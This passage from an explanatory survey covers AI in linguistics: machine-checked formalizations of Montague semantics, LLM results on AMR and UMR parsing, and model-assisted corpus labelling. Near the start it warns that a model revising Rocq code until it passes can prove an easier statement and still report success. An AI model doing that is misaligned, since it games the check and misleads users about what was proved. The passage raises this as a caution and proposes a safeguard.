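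Chatzikyriakidis and Talman found both mistakes by comparing their code with Montague's paper. They don't say whether a person or a model made them. A proof assistant guarantees that a theorem follows from the definitions in the file, which is a strict kind of agreement. But someone who knows the theory still has to read those definitions to check their validity, meaning whether they match the theory.

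The danger may be greater when a model writes the code. The Atlas has an experimental function in which a user enters a claim, a model proposes a Rocq version of it, and the model can try again if Rocq rejects the code. A model that revises until its code passes can end up proving an easier statement instead of the user's claim. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman warn that the model's report of success doesn't show that its theorem expresses the user's claim. One safeguard is to have the model prove consequences that follow from the right definitions but not from the wrong ones. Trying to prove "If something is necessary, it will always be true" would have exposed the faulty rule for necessity, but only to someone who knew that Montague's system has this consequence.

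Formalization has also exposed problems in the original papers. Taken literally, Montague's rules cannot generate two of the examples he printed, and the Atlas contains a proof of this and an amendment. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's dynamic predicate logic, from 1991, treats a sentence's meaning as the change it makes to the context. "A man came in" makes a man available for "he" to refer to in "He sat down". But "A man came in or a man came in" requires only that one side can be true, and leaves no man available afterward. A statement joined to itself by "or" is therefore not always equivalent to the statement alone, contrary to a law printed in the 1991 paper. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman proved a version of the law restricted to sentences that introduce nobody for later pronouns to refer to.

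In autumn 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote that no model had yet taught linguists anything new about language. These corrections go only slightly further, because they concern published theories rather than language itself, and people and models found them together.

### Linking theories to data

In a February 2026 post, Linglib (2026), Robert Hawkins introduced a related project, a Lean library in which theories share their definitions. Linguists usually build a small formal system for one paper and start again from nothing for the next. In Linglib, a meaning for "every" is defined once, and the theories that need it import it. If somebody changes the definition, Lean lists the theorems that no longer hold.

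The library keeps general theories, entries for particular words and recorded facts about speakers separate. Linking theorems then state that a theory predicts a recorded fact, such as the fact that people who hear "some" usually conclude "not all".

A standard account of this inference is the Rational Speech Acts model, which both projects include. A listener reasons about what a speaker would have said in each situation. Suppose there are two cookies, somebody has eaten zero, one or two of them, and the speaker can say "none", "some" or "all". Taken literally, "some" fits one cookie and two cookies equally well, so each gets a probability of 1/2, while "all" fits only two. The speaker prefers words in proportion to how well they pick out the truth:

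- If one cookie is gone, only "some" is true, so the speaker says it with probability 1.
- If two are gone, "some" has weight 1/2 and "all" has weight 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3.

A listener who hears "some" and considers all three situations equally likely beforehand weighs 1 against 1/3, which gives a probability of 3/4 for one cookie and 1/4 for two. The Atlas contains a proof of these exact values.

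In an ordinary program, a researcher types in which words are true in which situations. Linglib derives this from the definition of "some", so a change to the definition carries through to the prediction. This protects against inconsistency, but it offers less protection against a definition that was wrong from the start. If somebody had defined "some" as "exactly one", the listener would conclude "not all" with certainty, and a researcher could still prove a theorem linking the theory to the recorded inference. A different fact would be needed to reveal the error, such as that people can say "some, in fact all" without contradicting themselves.

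At its launch, Linglib contained 14 implementations of Rational Speech Acts papers and more than 50 files of recorded facts. Hawkins (2026) has since used it to compare nine theories of tense on 22 phenomena. The same comparison would be very laborious if it had to be made from nine papers in nine notations. The project page describes Linglib as an experiment in "AI for Linguistics" and asks readers to report inaccuracies. The linguists whose theories are in the library are best placed to find them, since they can tell at a glance whether a definition is the one they meant.

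## Annotating sentence meaning as AMR graphs

Formal semantic theories like Montague's give exact truth conditions, but only for small, carefully chosen fragments of a language. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a rougher scheme that annotators can apply to almost any English sentence, including those in news reports and forum posts. In *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013) hoped that a large collection of sentences with AMR graphs would help research on meaning as much as the Penn Treebank had helped parsing. Annotators need 7 to 10 minutes per sentence, so a model that did the work reliably would be very useful.

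### From a sentence to a graph

One of their examples is "The soldier hummed to the girl as she walked to town". The annotator first picks out the concepts, which become the nodes of the graph. Here the concepts are two events (humming and walking), two people and a town. "The", "to" and "as" get no nodes, and "she" gets no node of its own because it refers to the girl, who already has one.

Next the annotator chooses verb senses from PropBank, a dictionary that numbers the senses of English verbs and lists the participants each sense can have. The verbs here are hum-02 and walk-01. PropBank numbers the participants too. ARG0 is usually whoever performs the action, and the meaning of the others depends on the verb. With describe-01, for example, ARG0 is the describer, ARG1 is the thing described, and ARG2 is what the describer calls it.

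The soldier is ARG0 of hum-02. More general relations supply the remaining details: the girl is the beneficiary of the humming, the walk gives its time, and the town is the destination of the walk. The girl is also ARG0 of walk-01. She already has a node, so the annotator draws a second edge to it instead of adding another girl. In the usual notation, the result looks like this:

```
(h / hum-02
   :ARG0 (s / soldier)
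   :beneficiary (g / girl)
   :time (w / walk-01
      :ARG0 g
      :destination (t / town)))
```

The single letters name the nodes, and the slash means "is an instance of". The bare "g" in the fifth line points back to the girl.

Sentences with the same basic meaning get the same AMR graph, so "The boy destroyed the room" and "the boy's destruction of the room" share one. Negation can attach to different nodes, which separates "The boy doesn't have to go" from "The boy must not go". But the graph leaves out tense, plurals and articles, and doesn't show whether an event really happened. It also has no universal quantifier, so a semanticist couldn't use it to distinguish the two readings of "Every student read a book".

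Some of AMR's conventions are impossible to guess. AMR represents a history teacher as a person who teaches history, but a history professor as a professor with "history" as a modifier, because PropBank's "profess" doesn't describe what professors do.

### Scoring a graph with Smatch

The standard score for AMR comes from Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*. It breaks each graph into triples. The graph above has ten, five that say what each node is (such as "g is a girl") and five for the edges. If M is the number of matching triples, and T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of triples in the two graphs, then

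Smatch = 2 × M ÷ (T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub>).

This is the F1 score for triples. Suppose a model gets all five nodes right but makes two mistakes with the edges:

| Edge | Gold graph | Model's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Who hums | ARG0(h, s) | ARG0(h, s) |
| For whom | beneficiary(h, g) | beneficiary(h, g) |
| When | time(h, w) | time(h, w) |
| Who walks | ARG0(w, g) | ARG0(w, s) |
| Role of the town | destination(w, t) | location(w, t) |

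Eight triples match, so the Smatch score is 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. Both mistakes lower the score equally, although one only makes the town's role less specific and the other has the soldier walking instead of the girl.

The names of the nodes are arbitrary, so a program has to find the pairing of nodes that produces the most matches. Trying every pairing would take too long for all but the shortest sentences. The program therefore improves a rough pairing step by step, and restarts several times in case it stops at a pairing that isn't the best.

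Even high scores can be misleading for short sentences. Cai and Knight compare the graph for "the boy wants to go" with the one for "the boy wants the football". Four triples match, out of six in the first graph and five in the second, which gives a score of 0.73 even though the sentences differ in what the boy wants.

### How well human annotators agree

Banarescu and colleagues had four experts annotate 100 newswire sentences and 80 web sentences, then agree on a consensus graph for each. The experts' own graphs scored an average of 0.83 against the consensus for newswire and 0.79 for web text. When newly trained annotators worked on another 382 web sentences, their graphs scored 0.71 against each other.

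Comparing experts with a consensus annotation inflates their scores, because each expert helped to write the consensus. In the scores Cai and Knight published for four annotators working on 20 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the average is 0.83 against the consensus but only about 0.78 between annotators.

Specialized parsers, which learn from tens of thousands of annotated sentences, now reach or exceed these figures. In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) found that SPRING, a 2021 parser, scored 0.845 on the 1,898 test sentences of AMR 3.0, the main English collection. But an average over triples hides some weaknesses, and *AMR Parsing is Far from Solved* (2023) introduced GrAPES, a set of tests in 36 categories, to expose them. The human and parser scores also come from different sentences, so a difference of a point or two between them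 isn't meaningful.

### GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 30 sentences

*You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator* (Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed test of general language models on AMR, used only thirty sentences: ten from AMR 3.0, ten from an annotated English translation of *The Little Prince*, and ten from websites published in 2023. The researchers made the gold graphs for the last ten for the study, by correcting the output of the SPRING parser, so the models couldn't have seen them.

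They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in three ways. In the zero-shot test, the models received only a request for an AMR parse. In the five-shot test, they also received five similar sentences with their gold graphs. In the third test, they had to identify the main event and its participants and modifiers in plain English, without producing a graph.

The researchers scored the answers by hand at two levels. At the first level, they checked whether the output looked like AMR, whether it had the right main event and top node, and whether the whole graph was acceptable. The top node can differ from the main event because AMR can put a concept such as "and" above the events it joins. At the second level, they checked the participants and modifiers of each correctly identified event.

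The scoring was lenient. It ignored sense numbers, accepted synonyms, and didn't distinguish ARG0 from ARG1. For overall acceptability, an AMR expert asked only whether a graph could be a valid representation of the sentence under the guidelines, even if it differed from the gold graph. These are the first-level results:

| Model and prompt | Looks like AMR | Main event correct | Top node correct | Acceptable overall |
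|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 70% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 70% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-3, five examples | 100% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 100% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4, five examples | 100% | 70% | 60% | 10% |

GPT-4's 10% is about three sentences. The models had clearly seen AMR during training, since they could produce something that looked like it without an example. But they weren't benefiting much from memorized gold graphs, because their zero-shot results were almost the same for the 2023 sentences as for *The Little Prince*.

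In the second-level results below, the first figure in each cell is for five-shot graphs and the second is for plain-language answers.

| Model | All participants found | All modifiers of the event found | All modifiers of participants found | Something wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 40% / 50% | 40% / 30% | 10% / 20% | 40% / 40% |
| ChatGPT | 40% / 60% | 50% / 40% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 30% |
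| GPT-4 | 50% / 60% | 50% / 40% | 40% / 40% | 40% / 30% |

If the models had understood the sentences and only struggled with the notation, their plain-language answers should have been much better. They were slightly better on participants and slightly worse on event modifiers. With only 30 sentences, such small differences don't mean much.

GPT-4 made the same error in its graph and its plain-language answer for "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows". In this sentence, "and" joins two noun phrases describing what the man wakes to, and together they make up one participant in the waking. GPT-4 took the sentence to describe two separate events, and then had to invent participants and modifiers to fit.

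The models were most reliable on verbs with an ordinary subject and object. For a sentence about the K-pop industry, GPT-4 correctly identified "churn" as the main event, the K-pop music sphere as what does the churning, and the new songs as what comes out. It had more trouble when the main clause described little of the action. In "There was no issue as we boarded the train", it chose the boarding, rather than the absence of a problem, as the main event.

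Ettinger and colleagues also calculated Smatch for GPT-4's five-shot graphs. Some graphs were too malformed to score, so they first replaced each of these with a single placeholder node, then tried repairing them instead. AMRBart, a specialized parser, parsed the same sentences.

| Sentences | GPT-4, unrepaired | GPT-4, repaired by hand | AMRBart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMR 3.0 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
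| *The Little Prince* | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 2023 websites | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Formatting accounts for part of the gap, but most of it remains after repair.

### GPT-4o on the full test set

In *GPT makes a poor AMR parser*, Li and Fowlie (2025) ran a much larger test. They tested GPT-4o on all 1,898 test sentences of AMR 3.0, and GPT-3.5 on the 1,371 test sentences of the earlier AMR 2.0. A short program repaired common formatting errors, such as missing brackets, before scoring. They report Smatch on a scale from 0 to 100.

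| System | Test set | Smatch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | AMR 2.0 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | AMR 2.0 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5, one example with reasoning steps | AMR 2.0 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | AMR 2.0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, one example with reasoning steps | AMR 3.0 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | AMR 3.0 | 60 |
| LeakDistill, specialized parser | AMR 3.0 | 84.6 |

GPT-4o's best score is about the level of AMR parsing in 2014, when an early parser called JAMR scored 58 on an older test set, and well below the 71 that the newly trained human annotators scored. Invalid output was no longer the main problem, since with five examples, 86% of GPT-4o's graphs were valid as written and 98% were valid after the automatic repairs.

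The prompts with reasoning steps showed the model how to build a graph piece by piece. One version started from the main verb and worked down, and another built small parts of the graph first and then joined them. Neither improved the scores. GPT-3.5's score fell from 41 to 36, and this comparison is fair because both prompts had one example. GPT-4o's score fell from 60 to 55, but its prompt with reasoning had one example while its plain prompt had five, so having fewer examples may explain the whole drop. The drop is also little evidence about reasoning models, which don't rely on copying one demonstration.

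Li and Fowlie then ran GPT-4o's graphs through the GrAPES tests. The scores show the percentage of cases that each system got right.

| Category | GPT-4o, five examples | GPT-4o, reasoning steps | AMRBart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts rare in the AMR training data | 61 | 57 | 69 |
| Concepts absent from the AMR training data | 61 | 56 | 45 |
| Special entities | 64 | 55 | 77 |
| PropBank senses and roles | 30 | 25 | 63 |
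| Words that need several nodes | 14 | 4 | 84 |
| Ellipsis | 12 | 15 | 55 |
| Imperatives | 4 | 0 | 66 |
| Average of all categories | 48 | 42 | 72 |

GPT-4o did well at naming concepts, and beat AMRBart on concepts missing from AMRBart's training data. It did worst on AMR's own conventions. "Teacher", for example, needs two nodes, because AMR represents a teacher as a person who teaches. GPT-4o got only 14% of such words right.

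### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on the 55,635 training sentences of AMR 3.0 can cover most of AMR's conventions, which are too numerous to illustrate with a few examples in a prompt. *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025) fine-tuned four small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The best, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, scored 80.4 on the test set, compared with 85.4 for the best specialized system that the paper cites. The models were small enough to train on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so a linguistics department could afford to repeat the fine-tuning.

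Barta, Hamerlik and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AMR Parsing with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used an even smaller Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion parameters. It scored 79.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several graphs for the same sentence and learns to favor those that score above the group's average. They rewarded each graph for being valid, for giving each verb only the participants that PropBank allows, for correctly numbering the items joined by "and" or "or", and for its Smatch score. This training raised the result to 81.9.

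Barta and colleagues report that their model beat SPRING, which scored 80.2 in their test. Kumar and colleagues measured SPRING at 84.4 on the same test sentences. Both used Smatch++, a standardized version of the metric, yet their scores for SPRING differ by more than the new model's lead over it. On *The Little Prince*, which was not in the training data, SPRING scored 81.1 and the new model 78.3. It seems safer to say that fine-tuned language models come close to the specialized parsers than to say they have overtaken them.

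This also depends on having a large set of annotated English sentences. *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Vietnamese Abstract Meaning Representation* (Dinh, Ngo et al., 2025) fine-tuned several open models on Vietnamese AMR. The best scored 0.58, which was still among the top results in a shared competition.

### Misreading the sentence or not knowing the scheme

The prompted models may have done poorly because they analyzed the sentences badly, or because they analyzed them well enough but had not learned how AMR represents the analysis. The difference matters to linguists because a model that hasn't learned AMR can still learn it or use a simpler scheme, but changing the notation won't help a model that analyzes the sentence incorrectly.

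The GrAPES results suggest that the difficulty lies in the annotation scheme. GPT-4o scored 4% on imperatives, but it routinely follows instructions, so it probably can recognize an imperative and just hadn't learned how AMR marks one. Barta and colleagues' tiny Llama model scored 59% on imperatives after training, though it is very unlikely to understand commands better than GPT-4o does.

AMRBart's advantage also depends heavily on familiarity. In categories that GrAPES divides by whether an item occurred in the AMR training data, AMRBart averaged 93% on familiar items and GPT-4o 71%. On unfamiliar items, they were almost level, at 58% and 57%. (Li and Fowlie put GPT-4o's drop at 10%, but their own averages imply 20%.)

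Ettinger and colleagues conclude instead that the models' ability to analyze meaning may itself be limited. They did not penalize wrong sense numbers or participant numbers, yet the models still produced almost no acceptable graphs. The models also made the same kinds of errors in the plain-language test, which required no AMR notation.

The plain-language test still depends partly on AMR's conventions. It required GPT-4 to identify a sentence's "primary event" and separate participants from modifiers, which are technical notions. GPT-4 labelled "next to us" as a modifier of the luggage in a clause about putting luggage next to people. AMR treats the phrase as a participant in the putting, but a person without training might well get this wrong too. A better test would use questions whose answers don't depend on any annotation scheme, such as "What did he find when he woke?"

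The error on the "angry house" sentence is harder to explain away, because reading that sentence as two events is wrong under any annotation scheme. It is probably not the only such error.

In *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026) used GPT-4o to correct graphs produced by a trained parser, AMRBart. AMRBart turned a sentence into a graph and then back into a sentence. GPT-4o compared the new sentence with the original, one linguistic category at a time, and proposed repairs to the graph wherever the meaning had changed. In one case, AMRBart's graph showed the teacher leaving instead of the student, and GPT-4o moved the edge to the student.

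On the GrAPES sentences, the repairs raised Smatch from 0.800 to 0.822 when GPT-4o also received an automatic grammatical analysis of the sentence. They raised SemBLEU, which penalizes a misplaced edge more heavily because it scores longer chains of nodes, from 0.671 to 0.706. On the more ordinary sentences of AMR 3.0, Smatch rose only from 0.842 to 0.845. In a manual check of one run, the system was 91% accurate.

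GPT-4o could thus find errors of meaning in the output of a parser that scores over 20 points higher than it does, which suggests that understanding sentences is not its main problem. But it needed a carefully designed procedure to find them. When Yuen and colleagues simply asked it to repair the parser's output, it missed errors and introduced new ones.

Most of the gap between GPT-4o and the trained parsers is probably due to unfamiliarity with the AMR scheme, and some of it to misread sentences. Misreading probably played a larger part for the 2023 models. Nobody has measured the two shares directly, but experts could do so by marking each wrong triple as either a misunderstanding of the sentence or a breach of the guidelines.

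### Reasoning models and newer models

Very little of this evidence involves recent models. Kumar and colleagues asked two newer open models for AMR graphs without training them on the task. Qwen3-32B scored 0.12 and Ministral-14B scored 0.09. These scores are very low, but GPT-3.5 scored about the same without examples, at 0.14, and reached 0.50 with five. Both newer models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

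de Vergnette and Amblard (2026), in *Semantic Parsing for Evaluating Large Language Models*, tested several models on YARN, a representation that separates who did what from features such as tense and modality. The models captured time and negation more reliably than quantification. Extra semantic information in the prompt helped some and hurt others, and no setup was consistently best. The researchers conclude that current models still have a limited capacity to produce fully formal meaning representations.

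Yuen and colleagues tried two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.2, in place of GPT-4o. Both tended to make unnecessary repairs. This may be due more to the prompt than to the models, because Yuen and colleagues found that prompts have to be tailored to each model, and theirs worked best with GPT-4o. The models were also editing existing graphs, which is a different task from producing new ones.

There seems to be no published AMR score for a leading reasoning model that builds its graphs from scratch. The finding that GPT models are poor AMR parsers therefore applies only to models released between 2020 and 2024. Newer models have come close to specialized parsers on Arabic dependency trees when the prompt included similar annotated sentences, so an AMR score well above 60 would not be surprising. An obvious experiment is to give a current model the AMR guidelines, which were only 50 pages long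 in 2013, and the PropBank entries for the verbs in the sentence.

### Drafts for human annotators

A model that is too inaccurate to work alone can still be useful if correcting its graphs is quicker than drawing them from scratch. *Chinese UMR annotation* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), an extension of AMR designed for many languages. UMR adds information such as whether an event is ongoing or complete, how certain it is, and whether a pronoun is singular or plural. It also links events and people across sentences, though this experiment covered only single sentences.

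GPT-4 produced no well-formed graphs without examples, so the researchers gave it eight annotated sentences. They also tried adding worked reasoning, in which the model finds the main verb, then its participants, then the participants of each of those. This did not consistently change the scores, but at the lowest temperature it made every graph well formed. The annotators corrected these draft graphs.

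Four annotators worked on two Chinese news articles of 26 sentences each. Each person annotated one article from scratch and then corrected GPT-4's drafts for the other.

| Article | From scratch | From GPT-4 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 h 57 min; 9 h 3 min | 2 h 47 min; 2 h 52 min |
| 2 | 6 h 49 min; 8 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min; 3 h 8 min |

The average time per sentence fell from about 19 minutes to about 7. Some of this drop probably came from practice, since the annotators were trainees still learning the scheme, and all of them worked from scratch first and from drafts second. They had also met in between to discuss their disagreements. Having half of them start with the drafts would have separated the effect of the drafts from that of practice. Still, practice alone is unlikely to make people that much faster after 26 sentences.

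The drafts didn't have to be very good to be useful. Their Smatch scores for the two articles were 55 and 42, while two trainees' agreement with each other scored 61 and 53. F1 scores were higher for concepts (66 and 72) than for labeled relations (44 and 29). The annotators said that short sentences often came out nearly right and that GPT-4 usually handled shared nodes correctly. It had trouble with long compound words and sentences with several clauses, and it sometimes invented relations that UMR doesn't have.

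The gold standard behind these scores is shaky because it is the trainees' own consensus. For the second article, one trainee's graphs scored 88 against that consensus and the other's only 55, so the consensus must largely reflect the higher-scoring trainee's work.

More seriously, Sun and colleagues never scored the corrected drafts. An annotator who starts from a plausible graph may accept errors she wouldn't have made herself, in which case some of the time saved comes from checking less. Anyone who plans to use drafts should have a few sentences annotated both from drafts and from scratch, and compare the results.

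Drafts from a general model make the most sense where no trained parser exists. The first release of UMR had fewer than a thousand annotated sentences per language, too few to train a good parser. Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein (2025), in *SETUP*, have since reported an English UMR parser with a Smatch++ score of 91. For English AMR, a specialized parser gives a much better draft than GPT-4o did. Banarescu and colleagues found in 2013 that annotators could correct an existing AMR graph in 1 to 3 minutes.

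Annotators would save more time if the parser could flag the graphs that need correcting. Kumar and colleagues had six specialized parsers propose several graphs for each sentence, and treated disagreement among a parser's proposals as a sign of uncertainty. They measured how well this uncertainty identified the bad graphs, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. SPRING did best, averaging 0.27. That is enough to decide which graphs to check first, but annotators would still have to check the rest.

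## Labelling examples in corpora

Many questions in linguistics can be answered by labelling individual examples, without a tree or a graph for every sentence. To find out whether English speakers use "they" for one person more often than before, a linguist needs only a label for each "they". She searches a corpus, a large collection of texts, and gets a list of examples with some of the text around them. She or a paid assistant then sorts the examples into a few categories, following written guidelines.

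Labelling examples in a corpus should be easier for a model than building a whole structure. The search has already found the word, so the model can't overlook it or label the wrong stretch of text. The model picks one label from a short list, and a mistake on one example doesn't affect the next, whereas a parser that chooses the wrong main verb will attach other words wrongly too. Short guidelines also fit into a prompt more easily than all the conventions behind a treebank or AMR. Choosing the right label can still be hard, though, and there may be a hundred thousand examples to label.

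### Singular and plural "they"

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, compared 73 people with more than 40 combinations of model and prompt at labelling forms of "they" in 174 Reddit comments. The three labels were "plural" for groups, "singular" for specific people (as in "Judith Butler defended their stance"), and "generic" for phrases that pick out nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt").

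Some comments are easy to label, but others require context from elsewhere in the thread. One writer complains about "seeing them post on social media but not reply to their personal email". "Them" could refer to a person or a band, but an earlier comment mentions "an artist", so the right label is "singular".

The participants read a 250-word explanation and ten practice items, and each labelled 48 comments. The models got the same explanation but not the practice items, and labelled all the comments, one at a time. Some models could also open the original thread.

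| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best person | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, an open Chinese model | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.6% |
| GPT-5 | 93.1% |
| Majority vote of 48 people with some claim to expertise | 86.2% |
| Local linguistics students, average | 80.8% |
| Online workers without claimed expertise, average | 69.0% |
| Online workers who claimed expertise in English, average | 68.5% |

The best of the 73 human annotators made about two mistakes in her 48 items, while the best model that Hartmann lists scored only 89.9% on the same items. But with so many people labelling so few items each, the top scorer probably had some luck. The majority vote is a steadier comparison, and the best models clearly beat it.

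The human annotators were not a very strong comparison group. Online workers who claimed expertise in English scored no better than the others, and more than half of them failed Hartmann's later selection for quality. The gold standard also limits how finely the top scorers can be ranked, because Hartmann and a colleague agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, or about 89% agreement if three labels are equally common. Kimi K3 therefore matched the gold labels more often than the two linguists matched each other.

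Hartmann left out comments in which nobody could tell what "they" referred to. A real corpus contains such cases, and a good annotator has to recognise them. Hartmann cites work by Shore and colleagues in which models could either resolve clear references or detect unclear ones, but couldn't do both well at once.

GPT-5 had a related problem in deciding when to open the thread. With an ordinary prompt, it opened the thread for 28 of the 34 comments that needed it, but also for 78 that didn't. It labelled 94% of comments correctly when it didn't open the thread and 84% when it did. Some of that difference must come from its opening the thread for harder comments. But on the comments that needed the thread, GPT-5 scored higher in a run without access to it, so the extra text probably lowered its accuracy.

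The participants' written comments exposed a fault in the categories. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but they also classed any statement about all members of a group as generic. Many people followed the second rule, while the models tended to follow the first as written. Hartmann has since revised the scheme. Accepting "generic" as correct for the three items concerned raises the average of the 20 best-performing people only from 78.5% to 79.7%, so the fault explains little of their gap to the models. But a linguist would want to find such a fault before a model applies the scheme to a whole corpus.

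The dataset contained roughly equal numbers of the three types, whereas plural "they" is far more common in ordinary text. Hartmann estimates that the best model would reach 98.6% on text with natural proportions, because it made no mistakes on plurals. It did worst on specific singulars, the rare, newer use that many linguists would be looking for.

### "Consider" over two centuries

English speakers can say "They consider him intelligent", "They consider him to be intelligent" or "They consider him as intelligent". *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (Morin and Marttinen Larsson, 2026) used GPT-5 to label every example of "consider" in a large historical corpus of American English, in order to trace how these forms have competed since the 1820s.

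Many of the examples were irrelevant, because "consider" can also mean "think about", as in "Please consider all options before deciding". GPT-5 therefore first sorted all 99,406 examples into evaluative and other uses, and kept the 44,527 evaluative ones. It then labelled each of these by the form that followed the verb. The reported total of 143,933 lines adds the two steps together, so it counts the evaluative examples twice. The work took 58.6 hours in October 2025 and cost about $104. At ten seconds per label, a person would need 400 hours.

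The procedure has four phases. First, the researchers write a detailed prompt with definitions, examples and awkward cases. Their prompt included a test that classes a use of "consider" as evaluative if "to be" can go after the object without changing the meaning. By this test, "I consider him my best friend" is evaluative and "They considered the proposal" is not.

In the second phase, the researchers label at least three random samples themselves and compare their labels with the model's. If the model scores 95% or less on any sample, they revise the prompt and try again. In this phase they also found that GPT-5 got worse after about the first hundred examples in a batch of 200, so they settled on batches of 100.

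A script then sends the whole corpus to the model. In the last phase, the researchers check a sample of the finished labels, drawn from every decade and genre in proportion to its size. GPT-5 had correctly labelled 1,440 of the 1,454 sampled examples from the first pass (99.0%) and 1,416 of the 1,428 from the second (99.2%). The errors did not cluster in time, so they are very unlikely to have produced the historical trends.

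The two checks found different error rates. In the first, 11 of the 648 examples that GPT-5 had labelled evaluative were not, or 1.7%. At that rate, the second check should have found about 24 non-evaluative examples, but it found nine. Chance could account for some of the difference. A person choosing between "as" and "to be" may also forget to check whether the example is evaluative at all. Morin and Marttinen Larsson don't report how often two people agree on these labels, which would help show whether the accuracy figures can be trusted to the last percentage point.

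A year and a half earlier, the same two linguists had described a more laborious method in *Large corpora and large language models* (2025). They tutored Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a chat window by showing it about 500 labelled sentences and correcting its mistakes on others. It got 67% right in its first round without help and, after more feedback, 93% on a final test of 102 sentences. GPT-5 needed no tutoring, but by then the linguists had learned what to put in a prompt.

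### Nine tasks from Old English to film reviews

"They" and "consider" are single words in fairly modern English. Tichý and colleagues at Charles University in Prague tested 48 models on nine tasks, several of them involving older English with irregular spelling. The model saw one marked word or phrase at a time, with its context. These are the best results:

| Task | Typical decision | Best accuracy |
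|---|---|---|
| "Like" in conversation | Does it introduce reported speech or highlight what follows? | about 95% |
| "-ing" clauses | Which of three types is it? | about 98% |
| Early Modern English spelling | "fallynge" becomes "falling" | 98.0% |
| Learners' "in", "on" and "at" | Is the preposition right, and if not, what should it be? | 93.6% |
| Parts of speech in letters from 1690 to 1784 | Which of 139 tags fits? | about 97% |
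| Middle English nouns | Is "loues" a form of "loaf" or of "love"? | over 99% |
| Old English dictionary forms | "bocum" belongs under "boc" ("book") | 98.7% |
| Old English nouns | Is "handa" singular or plural? | about 98% |
| Film reviews | Is the comment positive or negative? | 95.3% |

A postgraduate student scored 93% on the Middle English nouns and a professor scored 99%, so the best models matched the professor. Expert annotators still outperformed the models on "like", scoring 98%.

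Each figure is the best of many runs, so anyone who runs a single model once should expect a slightly lower score. A model's score on one task also doesn't predict its score on another. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, scored above 90% on the "-ing" clauses but 61% on the grammatical number of Old English nouns. More expensive models weren't always more accurate, either. Tichý and colleagues could afford to test Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra only on "like", and both did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. The estimated price per label ranged from $0.00002 to $0.28 across all the models.

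In the letters, the best models got about 97% of the tags right, but their macro F1 was only about 87%, because many of the 139 tags are rare and the models often missed those. The researchers tried adding either the full official guide to the tags or a set of expert-tagged letters to the prompt. Accuracy was about the same with either, but macro F1 was about 10% better with the tagged letters, apparently because a few real examples of a rare tag helped the models more than a description of it.

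Models had the largest advantage over older software on the least standard writing. One example was a letter by a lower-class woman whose spelling was far from standard. CLAWS, an established automatic tagger, had tagged 77% of it correctly in an earlier study, and the best model run in the benchmark tagged 96% correctly.

Models sometimes scored low for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of English. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 32% on the spelling task because it wrote labels such as "no_change" instead of the modernised word.

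Where models scored highest, many of the remaining "errors" were faults in the gold standard or matters of opinion. In the Old English data, three examples of "fet" ("feet") were wrongly listed under the word for "vessel". Most of the best models' disagreements with the gold standard on noun number concerned "to handa", a phrase about possession. Tichý and colleagues consider the models' argument for the singular sound, and if they are right, the score rises above 99%. With learners' prepositions, most disagreements between the model and the annotator were about how strictly to correct. The annotator had changed "a tour in the centre of Europe" to "around the centre", which is surely a matter of taste, while the model left "I have been in Belfast" uncorrected.

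The film reviews have a different problem. The gold label for "light, cute and forgettable" is positive, so two models that called it negative were marked wrong. Tichý and colleagues attribute the label to a human annotator. By their own description, however, the dataset's creators labelled each sentence automatically, according to whether the whole review recommended the film, so a reader could judge a sentence correctly and still be marked wrong.

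### Checking answers against a dictionary

When the list of possible labels is long, a model may invent one. For example, finding every form of an Old English verb requires a corpus in which each word is labelled with its dictionary form, such as "cuman" ("to come") for "com" ("came"). A model can easily produce a dictionary form that looks right but doesn't exist, and including every Old English headword in every prompt would be expensive.

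Tichý and colleagues solved this with a validator, a small program that looks up each answer in a digital dictionary of Old English. If the headword exists with the right part of speech, the program accepts it, allowing for predefined differences in spelling. If not, it finds up to 30 headwords with similar spellings and prompts the model to choose again.

The validator improved all 13 runs that the researchers compared. The median gain was 6.5 percentage points in accuracy and 20.5 in macro F1. Macro F1 rose more because every invented form counts as an extra label with a score of zero. The validator intervened on 3,418 of 36,998 answers, correcting 2,715 wrong ones and making 220 right ones wrong. Nearly all of these new errors came from asking the model again. When the validator only adjusted the spelling, it corrected 560 answers and made one right answer wrong.

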